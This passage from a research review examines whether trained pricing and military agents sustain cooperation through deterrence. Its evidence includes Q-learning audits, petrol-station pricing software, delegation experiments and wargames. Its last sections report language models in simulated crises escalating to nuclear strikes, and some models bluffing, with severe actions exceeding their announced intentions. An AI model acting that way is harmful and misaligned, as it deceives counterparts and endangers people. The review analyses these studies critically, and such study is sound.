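In the original test, the firm that makes the forced cut returns to its learned table one period later. A firm that knew its rival's table could instead plan its next several prices together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for every agent. If the rival's table stays fixed, the market becomes a one-player problem with 225 situations and 15 choices in each, which a computer can solve exactly.

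The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average and by 94% at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

In the border game, pressing once can lower a delegate's total payoff even when pressing twice in a row would raise it slightly. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs with δ = 0.95, and suppose one delegate has learned to hold back in every situation while its rival plays win-stay, lose-shift. If both keep holding back, the delegate's total is 60. If the delegate is forced to press once, it earns 4 and then goes back to holding back. The rival has meanwhile switched to pressing, earns 4 by doing so, and keeps pressing, so the delegate gets 1 in every later round and its total falls to 23. But if the delegate pressed a second time, the rival would return to restraint. The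 delegate would then have earned 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 3, which is slightly better because the larger payoff comes first. The forced-press test would miss this because it controls the delegate for only one round, after which the delegate follows its learned table and holds back while the rival presses.

This also helps reconcile the 17.5% with the gain of only 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues reported. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the earlier procedure measured what an agent could gain by changing one price and then following its own table again, and only in situations that the pair reached. In theory, checking single changes is enough to establish an equilibrium if none is profitable in any situation, including those that never arise. Trained agents often choose poorly in those situations, so a plan that passes through them can be profitable even when no single change from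 the usual path is.

A firm would need to know its rival's entire table to find the best plan, and the rival would have to leave that table unchanged while losing money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that no learning agent calculates this way. They use the calculation to measure how much profit the pair forgoes. By that measure, the threat deters a one-period price cut but not the departure that a well-informed rival would choose.

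The size of the gain depends on how the agents are trained. Most of the pairs trained for a fixed two million periods, and the simulation restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues trained theirs without restarts until the agents' choices stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by that rule, the one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, and the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop suggests that longer training reduces the gain. All the results come from agents that store their policies in tables, in a single market with one value of δ. Nobody has run the same tests on pricing agents with neural networks.

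### A partner that really punishes

Deterrence also requires an agent that holds back when threatened. To test whether trained agents do, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each one with a program that plays grim trigger and started each match at the high price. A random starting price would often have triggered punishment immediately, leaving the agent with no cooperation to preserve.

Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) had undercut the program and triggered the permanent punishment. None of them went back to cooperating. The collusion index averaged 0.155 across nine scripted partners, including some that never punish, and was only 0.22 against a partner that always charged the monopoly price.

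These agents had no general habit of respecting threats. But they had never played against the program and could not learn from it, so the test measures how well their behaviour carries over to a new opponent more than whether their training partners had deterred them. A Q-learner trained against grim trigger might learn not to undercut the high price.

The agents' tables were large enough to hold a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in tables of the same size. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and otherwise cooperates. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, it punished for exactly five periods and then returned to the high price. The other rule punishes forever. It needs only a one-period memory because it charges the competitive price whenever it charged that price in the last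 period.

In these handwritten tables, punishment and cooperation fill separate, continuous blocks of prices. The learned tables look random at almost all prices other than those the pair normally charges. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, which studied learners without memory, suggested that memory would make collusion much stronger by letting algorithms learn rewards and punishments. The audited agents had memory, but training did not produce rules like those in the handwritten tables.

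### Pairing trained agents with strangers

Rematching tests pair an agent with a new partner that trained in the same way. High prices should persist if the agent has learned its own strategy for sustaining them, but not if they depend on a convention between the original partners.

Calvano and colleagues let their trained agents keep learning when they paired them with new rivals. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before it began to recover. Because the agents were still learning, their later profits don't show how much of the old behaviour had carried over.

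Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore switched off the agents' learning after training. In a similar market with 20 prices, they paired agents from separate training runs that differed only in their random numbers. With their training partners, the agents had earned between 70% and 87% of the extra profit available from collusion. With the new partners, profits fell on average to the competitive level and stayed there no matter how long the agents played. When the new rival also had different costs from the training partner, the extra profit fell by 72% on average.

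Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the frozen test on their own agents in 2,000 random matchings, averaging each over all 225 starting points. The collusion index fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price, because agents that charged the same price had learned different ways of returning to it after a disturbance. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that their agents' responses to price cuts differed greatly, even between two pairs with identical final prices.

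If cooperation collapses when algorithms meet new partners, that does not prove that the original partners failed to deter each other. In the two-price market, two grim-trigger firms deter each other, and so do two win-stay, lose-shift firms. But a grim-trigger firm paired with a win-stay, lose-shift firm keeps the high price only if both start there. Otherwise, the grim-trigger firm charges the low price forever while its partner alternates between the high and low prices, and together they earn little more than under competition.

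Either way, the result matters to anyone deploying a frozen agent, because its first real opponent will almost certainly be one it didn't train against. Continued learning can repair the damage. In Eschenbaum and colleagues' simulations, agents that kept updating their tables without exploring regained fairly high profits, but so slowly that the researchers doubt any firm would wait.

They also found that high prices could survive a change of partner when each agent saw only its own last price. In that setting, agents with higher production costs earned high profits in training and almost exactly the same profits with new partners. These high prices carried over best, but the threat of retaliation could not have supported them, because an agent that cannot see its rival's price cannot retaliate against a price cut.

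### The case for genuine collusion

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues defended their reading by testing whether high prices also appear when punishment is impossible. Prices should still be high in that case if agents keep them high only because they have failed to notice that undercutting is profitable. The test used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers willing to pay up to 2.

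Agents without memory, which cannot punish, almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07, if they explored at random. Agents with memory also priced competitively when δ was low. Calvano and colleagues found that only patient agents with memory reached high prices, earning more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and that these agents punished forced price cuts. Agents that explored mechanically rather than at random charged high prices even when δ was close to zero, and they did not punish cuts.

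Memory and patience also affect how well a Q-learner learns, but this pattern is compatible with the audit even if taken at face value. The 2023 study shows that high prices depend on conditions that let agents respond to each other, and the audit shows that the responses they learn leave some departures profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the learned collusion as genuine when tested against a one-period cut but spurious when tested against the best plan.

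More recent support for the punishment reading comes from an attempt to prevent collusion. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) treat learned policies as simple penal codes, a punishment scheme that the economist Dilip Abreu analysed in 1988. A simple penal code has one path for normal play and one punishment path for each player. If one player alone departs from the current path, everyone switches to that player's punishment path, and following the code is always a best response. Sivachandran and Paleja state that they assume learned policies have this form and have not established it.

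The method measures how much an agent's behaviour depends on what its rival has just done. It calculates how much each action's probability differs after an offence, adds up the sizes of these differences and halves the total. A border delegate that presses 60% of the time after an attack and 10% of the time after a peaceful round would score 0.5. During training, the method subtracts a multiple of this score from the agent's reward, which penalizes retaliation. It also trains each agent on invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not react.

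The penalty and the invented experiences together almost eliminated collusion in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Average profit over 20 runs fell from 0.88 to 0.003, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. The penalty alone lowered profits only partway, though with a heavy penalty the rival stopped responding to a forced price cut. The invented experiences alone made almost no difference.

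That last result is some evidence against the view that high prices persist only through ignorance. The agents repeatedly received examples of profitable undercutting, yet they kept their prices high as long as their rivals still retaliated. However, five invented experiences for every hundred real periods may have been too few to change their behavior. The success of the penalty is harder to interpret, because it applies to any tendency to charge less after the rival has charged less, whether or not that tendency makes undercutting unprofitable. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a true penal code must score above a certain minimum, but a tit-for-tat firm facing a partner that always charges the high price would also have a high score, and that pair is not an equilibrium.

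Part of the disagreement is about what to call collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that the term covers at least three related phenomena. High prices can also arise without a threat or a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that the essential point is that deploying an algorithm is a form of commitment. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, if one firm fixes its price at 1.60, its rival's best response is to charge about 1.53. Both prices are above the competitive price of 1.47, though neither firm has threatened the other. The first firm earns about 0.237 and the second 0.278, compared with 0.223 each under competition.

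### Enforced calm and untested calm

Training can produce stable behavior that neither agent tests. As two agents explore less, they spend more of their time at a few prices, and their estimates for those prices become accurate. Most other entries in their tables keep their starting values or reflect a few early experiences, so the agents can miss a profitable departure. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this is what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side has correct beliefs about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

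If this account is correct, spreading the same amount of training over more possible prices should weaken coordination. In their simulations it did, with the collusion index falling from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues let training continue until behaviour settled and found a smaller effect, with a profit gain of 70% at 100 prices, so part of the decline probably comes from fixing the amount of training.

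Calm is enforced when each side would lose by breaking it in any available way. This was true of the firms that learned win-stay, lose-shift in the two-price market. If a side could profit by breaking the calm but neither tries, the calm is untested. Most of the audited pairs were in between. A firm would have lost money by cutting its price once and then resuming its old behaviour, but it could have gained by planning its next moves.

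Price records cannot distinguish these cases, and a forced one-period price cut cannot fully distinguish them, since 92% of the audited pairs passed that test. To find out whether retaliation enforces the calm between two frozen agents, an analyst has to run copies of both in a simulator and search for the most profitable way to break the calm. A state that inspected only its own delegate could not do this, because the answer also depends on the rival's delegate.

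## Evidence from real markets and from people who delegate

Researchers who study real markets usually see only prices. They often don't know which firms use pricing programs, and they cannot test copies of two rival programs in a simulator. Laboratory experiments give researchers more control and also show what people do when they can choose whether to delegate, a choice that the pricing simulations leave out.

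### Finding the algorithms at German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of deployed pricing software. It covers about 16,000 petrol stations in Germany from 2016 to 2018. Such software became widely available there in 2017. German stations must report each price change to a public authority within a minute, and websites and apps then publish it, so pricing software can track rivals' prices as easily as researchers can.

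No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary with the same title, list four markers: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to competitors, the reaction to crude oil prices, and the reaction to local weather. For each marker, the researchers used a statistical test to find the week of a station's sharpest change, called a break. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this criterion, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

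The breaks were modest for software. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that stations with a break in the number of price changes went from an average of six changes a day to nine, and stations with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54.

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so comparing them directly with other stations could mislead. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise or support new software, and conditions at a single station should not affect whether headquarters does so.

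The researchers could still have mistaken a change in a brand's pricing policy for software, because they inferred the brand's adoption from the same breaks. But margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, as they would have if the brand had simply raised prices everywhere.

### What happened to margins

A station's margin is the retail price minus tax and the wholesale price. Clark and Ershov put the average effect of adoption at about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. The increase was then almost 40% compared with markets where none did. (Ershov gave a figure of 30% in a 2024 talk, according to MSI (2024), which hosted it.)

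The draft gives more detail, although its method of finding adopters differed slightly:

| Market (postcode area) | Change in average margin, in cents per litre |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | +0.3, not statistically significant |
| Two stations, one adopted | −0.8, not statistically significant |
| Two stations, both adopted | +3.2, or about 38% |

If the software only predicted demand or tracked wholesale prices better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. Those stations showed no clear gain, which suggests that margins rose because of how competing stations responded to each other. The size of the increase is uncertain because both stations adopted the software in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets. The estimate is 3.2 cents, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 5.6 cents.

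The increase took about a year to appear. Margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted and 1.2 cents higher in the next six, but neither figure was significant at the 5% level. After a year, the difference was 3.9 cents. Assad and colleagues see this as a sign that the programs gradually learned to avoid competition. If the programs had failed to learn how to compete, margins should have been high at the start and then fallen.

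The delay has other possible explanations. The data end in December 2018, so the researchers could observe a market for more than a year after adoption only if both of its stations had adopted the software by late 2017. These early adopters may differ from later ones. Software companies may also have improved their products during that year.

The stations' behaviour changed along with their margins. Once both had adopted, the chance that one would respond to the other's price cut with its own within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points. They did not become quicker to follow price increases. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its rival on about 10% of days, and this almost stopped when both adopted. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other's responses that undercutting is unprofitable.

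### Why the data cannot identify a learner

A person could have written a rule that does the same thing: match any price cut within five minutes. In fact, the German market already had a similar rule. In 2015 Shell promised its loyalty-card customers that each of its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within half an hour. According to two studies cited in the draft, average petrol prices then rose very quickly. (The draft's main results hold without Shell's stations.)

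*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) also shows, in a theoretical model, that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium. The model predicts the largest effect when one firm has much better pricing technology than the other. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in a station's margin when only its rival adopted a pricing algorithm, which is evidence against this model but not against explanations based on fixed rules in general.

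The companies that sell the software reveal little about it. One, the Danish firm a2i Systems, has published an outline of an algorithm that collects market data, uses a neural network to predict outcomes and then sets a price. The outline doesn't mention deliberate exploration, and Assad and colleagues think the algorithm sounds closer to passive learning, in which a program learns from past responses without experimenting. A passive learner that maximises only its current profit cannot reach a collusive equilibrium.

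It is also unclear whether a2i's software ran at any German station. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that it had been available in Germany since the summer, and Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted it. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given station used a fixed rule, a policy frozen after training or an algorithm that kept learning, or whether neighbouring stations bought the same product. The study is good evidence that competition can soften when all sides delegate, but it can't show that learning was the reason.

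### Two fixed rules and a textbook

In a well-documented case on Amazon, fixed pricing rules drove each other's prices up. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in an April 2011 blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Someone in his lab had looked for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

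Eisen watched the prices and worked out the sellers' rules, which The Register (2011) quotes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook started the day at a price B, it therefore ended the day at

B × 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684 × B.

Both prices rose by about 27% a day. If profnath was charging the $1,730,045.91, the other seller's next price would have been about $2.2 million. Ten more daily cycles would have multiplied that by 10.78 to reach $23.7 million, within $40 of the highest price Eisen recorded. The price peaked on 18 April and fell after profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011).

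Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath's rule kept its price just below its competitor's. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports Eisen's guess that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a higher price because it would have had to buy a copy to fill an order. But neither rule had an upper limit, and two such rules drive prices up whenever the product of their multipliers is above 1.

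The same could happen at the border if each state's rule set its force as a multiple of the other's. If one state always answered with 10% less force and the other with 20% more, each exchange would multiply the force by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Force would double in about nine exchanges, even though one side reduced it every time.

Runaway escalation therefore doesn't require learning, but one anecdote can't show whether learners would be more or less prone to it. The sellers' rules, as Eisen reconstructed them, didn't depend on sales, whereas a learner rewarded for profit would at least have had feedback that it was earning nothing.

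### People who can delegate to a trained algorithm

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 300 participants in which the researchers could see who delegated, whereas researchers in Germany had to guess. Each participant ran one of two firms selling the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm and would pay at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If one charged 3 instead, it earned 180 and the other earned nothing.

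After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. Participants played five games with changing partners under one of three conditions, with 100 people in each condition. In the first, they set all prices themselves. In the second, they could hand over all pricing decisions to an algorithm at the start of each game. In the third, they could ask for the algorithm's advice at the start of each game but override it in any round.

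The algorithm was a frozen policy that had learned win-stay, lose-shift through Q-learning against other algorithms. It charged 4 in the first round and continued to do so as long as both firms charged 4. If either firm charged a different price, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. Participants knew that it had learned its strategy by itself in simulations and would not change during the experiment, and they practised against it first.

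The threat of punishment in this policy made undercutting unprofitable. A firm that undercut once and then accepted the punishment earned 210 over two rounds (180, then 30), while a firm that kept cooperating earned 240 (120 in each round). Two algorithms using this policy against each other charged 4 in every round.

People delegated often, but less so as they gained experience. On average, 53% handed over control when they could not take it back during the game, and 82% chose the algorithm when they could override it. Prices did not follow the pattern that the researchers had expected:

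| Condition | Average market price, first game | Average market price, last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Advice available | 2.09 | 2.22 |

By the last game, prices were significantly higher when people played without an algorithm than when they delegated fully to one or received advice from one. People playing without an algorithm learned to cooperate as the experiment went on. Full delegation raised prices at first, but over all five games its average price was not significantly different from the average without an algorithm, while advice lowered the average.

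### Exploiting someone else's algorithm

When full delegation was available, about half of the markets paired an algorithm with a person. In 35% of these mixed markets, the person undercut the algorithm, joined it at the punishment price of 1, and repeated the cycle as soon as it returned to 4. This earned the person 105 per round on average, less than the 120 from steady cooperation. The delegating participant would get only 15 per round from a perfect cycle, and in practice got about 21. In the other mixed markets, delegating participants averaged 90.

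Normann and colleagues think these people cared more about beating their opponent than about their own earnings. But they also cite an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2023), in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot they knew was playing grim trigger. Most participants defected too often for their own good, even though no other person could lose money. Some of the undercutting may therefore have come from poor judgement rather than a wish to win.

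People could usually tell when they faced an algorithm, so the deterrent did not fail for lack of information. After games in which their opponent had fully delegated, they estimated the chance of this at 81% on average, compared with 38% after other games. Many exploited the algorithm anyway. A state that deploys a frozen policy with a sound deterrent could face the same problem if the rival's leaders care more about coming out ahead than about their own losses.

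The algorithm could not adapt to the cycle, so the experiment does not show how an algorithm that kept learning would have performed. Such an algorithm might have stopped returning to 4 after repeated undercutting, which would have protected its owner from exploitation but also ended cooperation.

Delegating was still the better choice on average. Against an opponent who delegated, a participant earned 120 per round by delegating and 95 by keeping control. Against an opponent who kept control, a participant earned 57 by delegating and 50 by keeping control. But many participants who delegated had bad experiences, which may have put people off delegating. In the first game, 59% of those who delegated and met a human opponent earned less than the average for games between two humans.

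Before they chose, participants had also seen less encouraging figures from an earlier experiment by Werner, which used the same algorithm but assigned people to use it or not. When two algorithms played each other, each earned 2,120 over a game, while two people playing each other earned 1,313 each. In mixed markets the algorithm earned 1,190 and the person 1,577. With these figures, delegating earns more than keeping control only if the chance that the opponent also delegates is above about 18%. As at the German petrol stations, the large gain came only when both sides delegated.

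The option to delegate also affected people who did not use it. When neither participant delegated, prices were lower than in the condition without an algorithm, although the two situations were otherwise identical. This may be partly because less cooperative people kept control. Some participants also began by testing whether their opponent was an algorithm, which could ruin cooperation between two people from the start.

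### Overriding the algorithm's advice

Most participants who could override the algorithm asked for its advice, but they often ignored it. When it recommended a price of 4, they followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. When it recommended the punishment price of 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time. These higher prices prolonged the punishment, because the algorithm recommended 4 again only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round. In markets where only one side used the algorithm, punishments lasted three rounds on average instead of one, and the longest punishment in any market with advice lasted 21 rounds.

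Human control at the border could cause the same problem. Two programs that use win-stay, lose-shift recover quickly from a false alarm if left alone. But if a commander on one side overrides the program and holds back a round early, the other program's pressing succeeds, so it presses again. The commander's restraint prolongs the fighting unless the commander knows what would make the other program hold back.

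## Simulated military conflicts played by trained agents

The studies covered so far put trained agents into two-by-two games, small grids and markets. Researchers have also put them into simulated military conflicts, but very few have trained a reinforcement learner for a crisis, in which both sides can still decide not to fight. Most military learners train in battles that have already begun, and most agents in simulated crises are language models, which learned from text rather than from playing the game.

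### A learner that assumes the worst

The study closest to the border example is an undergraduate project, *Teaching Machines to Deter* (Taylor, 2026), which trained two agents against each other in a simplified deterrence game. Their actions included escalating, showing restraint and keeping things as they were ("Maintain"). The reward took account of the drawbacks of escalation, the danger of being the only side exposed and the stabilising benefit of restraint. Both agents ended up choosing Maintain in most situations.

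The agents used minimax-Q, a version of Q-learning that Michael Littman introduced in 1994 for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Instead of one estimate for each of its own actions, a minimax-Q learner stores one for each pair of actions, its own a and the rival's o, and updates it by

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, o) + α · [ r + δ · V(s′) ].

V(s′) replaces the maximum in the ordinary formula. It is the highest average payoff the agent can guarantee itself from the new situation onwards, whatever the rival does. To find it, the agent considers every way of mixing its actions, works out the rival's most damaging reply to each mixture, and picks the mixture with the best worst-case result.

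A minimax-Q delegate chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff. In the border prisoner's dilemma, the worst payoff is 1 for holding back and 2 for pressing, so the delegate presses. In chicken, the worst payoffs are 1 and −10, so it holds back. The worst case is the same after every round, so future rounds don't change either choice. Two such delegates would press forever in the prisoner's dilemma and hold back forever in chicken, where ordinary learners tend to split into an aggressor and a side that yields. But no threat of retaliation deters pressing in chicken. If one state replaced its delegate with a rule that always presses, the other state's delegate would keep yielding and earn 1 a round.

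Assuming the worst about a rival makes sense in a zero-sum game, because the rival can help itself only by hurting the other side. The two sides' payoffs always total zero, so peace cannot make both better off than war. If the game also treats the two sides alike, each gets zero from either mutual restraint or mutual escalation. The border game isn't zero-sum, because the two sides together earn 6 a round from mutual restraint, compared with 4 from mutual pressing in the prisoner's dilemma and −20 in chicken.

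A table of invented payoffs for such a game shows how Maintain can win:

| This side's choice | Rival escalates | Rival maintains | Rival shows restraint | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Maintain | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Show restraint | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The designer's choice of rewards determines which action has the best worst case. Here it is Maintain, but only because a side that escalates loses 1 when its rival maintains. If that side gained 1 instead and its rival lost 1, Escalate would have the best worst case, and both agents would escalate in every round.

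Taylor calls the project a proof of concept and concludes that patterns consistent with deterrence can arise from worst-case learning. The agents avoided escalation, but their reward already penalized escalation and credited restraint. Their steady use of Maintain also doesn't show that either agent was deterred. In the invented game, a minimax-Q agent would choose Maintain even against a rival that always showed restraint, although the agent would get 2 instead of 1 by escalating.

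### Agents trained to win battles

In Atlatl, a wargame that Chris Darken wrote at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, red and blue forces take turns on a grid of hexagons. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) trained agents on an Atlatl scenario with about a billion possible states to find a security policy for each side. Such a policy guarantees its side a certain reward against any opponent. Against 16 scripted opponents, the blue agent's policy earned at least what its table of learned values predicted, but the red agent's earned less than predicted against some of them.

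*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) also used Atlatl, with learned agents making the high-level decisions and scripts carrying out the lower-level tasks. This combination performed better, but a full hierarchy of learned agents brought no improvement in initial tests. A military delegate could therefore easily combine learning with fixed rules, which would make it even harder for a rival to work out which kind it faces.

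The reward can change how aggressively such an agent fights. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) trained an agent for Generals.io, an online game in which players gather armies, seize land and castles, and try to capture the opposing general. At first the agent quickly learned to spend most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off. The researchers then added a reward for being ahead in land, army and castles. For land, it depends on

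log(own land / enemy land),

which they scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With this reward the agent built up a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks.

This caution is aimed at winning. The added term rises by the same amount whether the agent doubles its own land or halves the enemy's, so it rewards damage to the enemy as much as growth. In both Atlatl and Generals.io, the battle has already begun before the agent's first move, so the agent never decides whether to start it.

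The board game Diplomacy is somewhat closer to a crisis. Seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, moving simultaneously, and a power that holds 18 centres wins outright. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they can show goodwill only through their moves, such as supporting another power's attack. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent without records of human play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, but in the full game it learned a strategy incompatible with those of agents whose training began with human games. Pricing algorithms were similarly incompatible with partners from other training runs.

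Diplomacy agents can stop fighting, since they can leave their units where they are and the players can end a game in a draw. But the players divide a fixed score, so peace can never leave all of them better off, and a player loses nothing in a war except centres. A state that trained its border delegate this way would have left out the outcome in which both sides score 3.

### Language models in simulated crises

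A large language model learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of writing. Its developer usually then trains it further on people's ratings of its answers, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simulated crisis, researchers describe the situation in a prompt and the model chooses an action. The model does not change during the game, so it is a kind of frozen policy, though nobody trained it on that game. It can still adapt to its rival because each turn's prompt includes a record of earlier turns.

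Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Each of five language models controlled eight fictional nations in three scenarios, with ten simulations per combination. The researchers scored every action by its severity and gave negative scores to de-escalation. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly during the simulations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) summarize the study in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and add that some models fell into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The models tested are now several generations old.

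In *AI Arms and Influence*, a more recent and more elaborate study, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War.

In each turn, both models chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions. Payne numbered the actions but showed the models only descriptions. The numbers run from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with a return to the starting positions at 0, nuclear signalling at 125 and a limited nuclear strike at 450. Each model also announced an intended action, which could be a bluff. An action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it up by one to three rungs. The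 other side saw only the result and could not tell it was an accident.

The scoring favours escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game. If both sides hold back, neither gains anything, so the game has no equivalent of the 3 that each side earns from restraint at the border. Heavy fighting wears down both sides' forces, but territory decides the winner. A side can even win by launching all-out nuclear war, unless both sides launch it in the same turn.

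| Model | Games in which it chose or reached 450 or above | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | One game | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Two games, both through accidents | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.)

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That figure counts every action numbered 450 or above, including two actions (850 and 950) in which a state only threatens a strategic strike, so the share of games in which a state fired a nuclear weapon may be lower. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

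No model chose any of the eight actions below 0, such as a small withdrawal or a symbolic concession. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting positions, in about 7% of their choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and suggests that training may let models learn escalation but not capitulation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring, because a side that concedes loses more ground whatever the other side does.

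### Threats, deadlines and human feedback

Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats in Payne's games. They de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that begins with signalling, and after 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. For actions at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in its main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix. All of these rates look low, but judging the threats' effect would require knowing how often opponents de-escalated after a turn without a threat.

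The rates also depend heavily on which model made the threat. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, and its actions often fell short of them. Its opponents noted this in their written reasoning and discounted its announcements. When the stakes were low, Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time, but 60% to 70% of its more severe actions went further than it had announced. A rival that trusted Claude because of its early record would have been badly prepared for its later actions.

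GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. In nine games the scenario set no time limit, though play stopped after 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. Payne recorded the highest rung on the escalation ladder that GPT-5.2 reached in each game, and the median was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In a contest over mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, reasoned that it would certainly lose without a nuclear strike, and won by launching a limited one.

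A last turn removes the fear of retaliation, as in any repeated game with a known end. But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in content. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they read about the nuclear taboo and then that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' content.

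He attributes GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games to human feedback. Raters reward answers that seem helpful and harmless, so a model may come to treat de-escalation as good in itself, even when it leads to defeat. He thinks the deadline games suggest that such training sets a high threshold for escalation but doesn't rule it out. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, the top rung at 1,000. It chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, where it described its choice as a controlled strike on military targets, but accidents raised both to 1,000. Avoiding the top rung gave limited protection, since an accident of a single rung turns 950 into 1,000.

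Payne says that he cannot prove this, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained the model. Human feedback alone also cannot guarantee restraint, since four of the five models in the study by Rivera and colleagues had received it and still escalated. Human feedback could still explain differences between models if companies ask their raters for different things.

The restraint GPT-5.2 showed worked only when its opponent was also restrained. When it played a copy of itself without a deadline, neither side went above nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory. It played the same way against the other two models and lost every open-ended game. A state that chose a delegate for its restraint would have to consider how the rival's delegate responds to restraint. The study had only 21 games, however, so each of these patterns rests on a few cases.

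### When the first attack ends the game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing. The prompt ranks the four outcomes in the same order as the border's prisoner's dilemma but gives no numerical payoffs. The first attack ends the game, so neither agent can retaliate.

Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played 20 games under each of four conditions. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one condition.

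| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents, told that there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% |

Wars usually broke out at once. In the first condition, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period. GPT-5 justified attacking immediately as a way to avoid the worst outcome. A minimax-Q learner chooses its actions the same way. This reasoning ignores how likely the worst outcome is.

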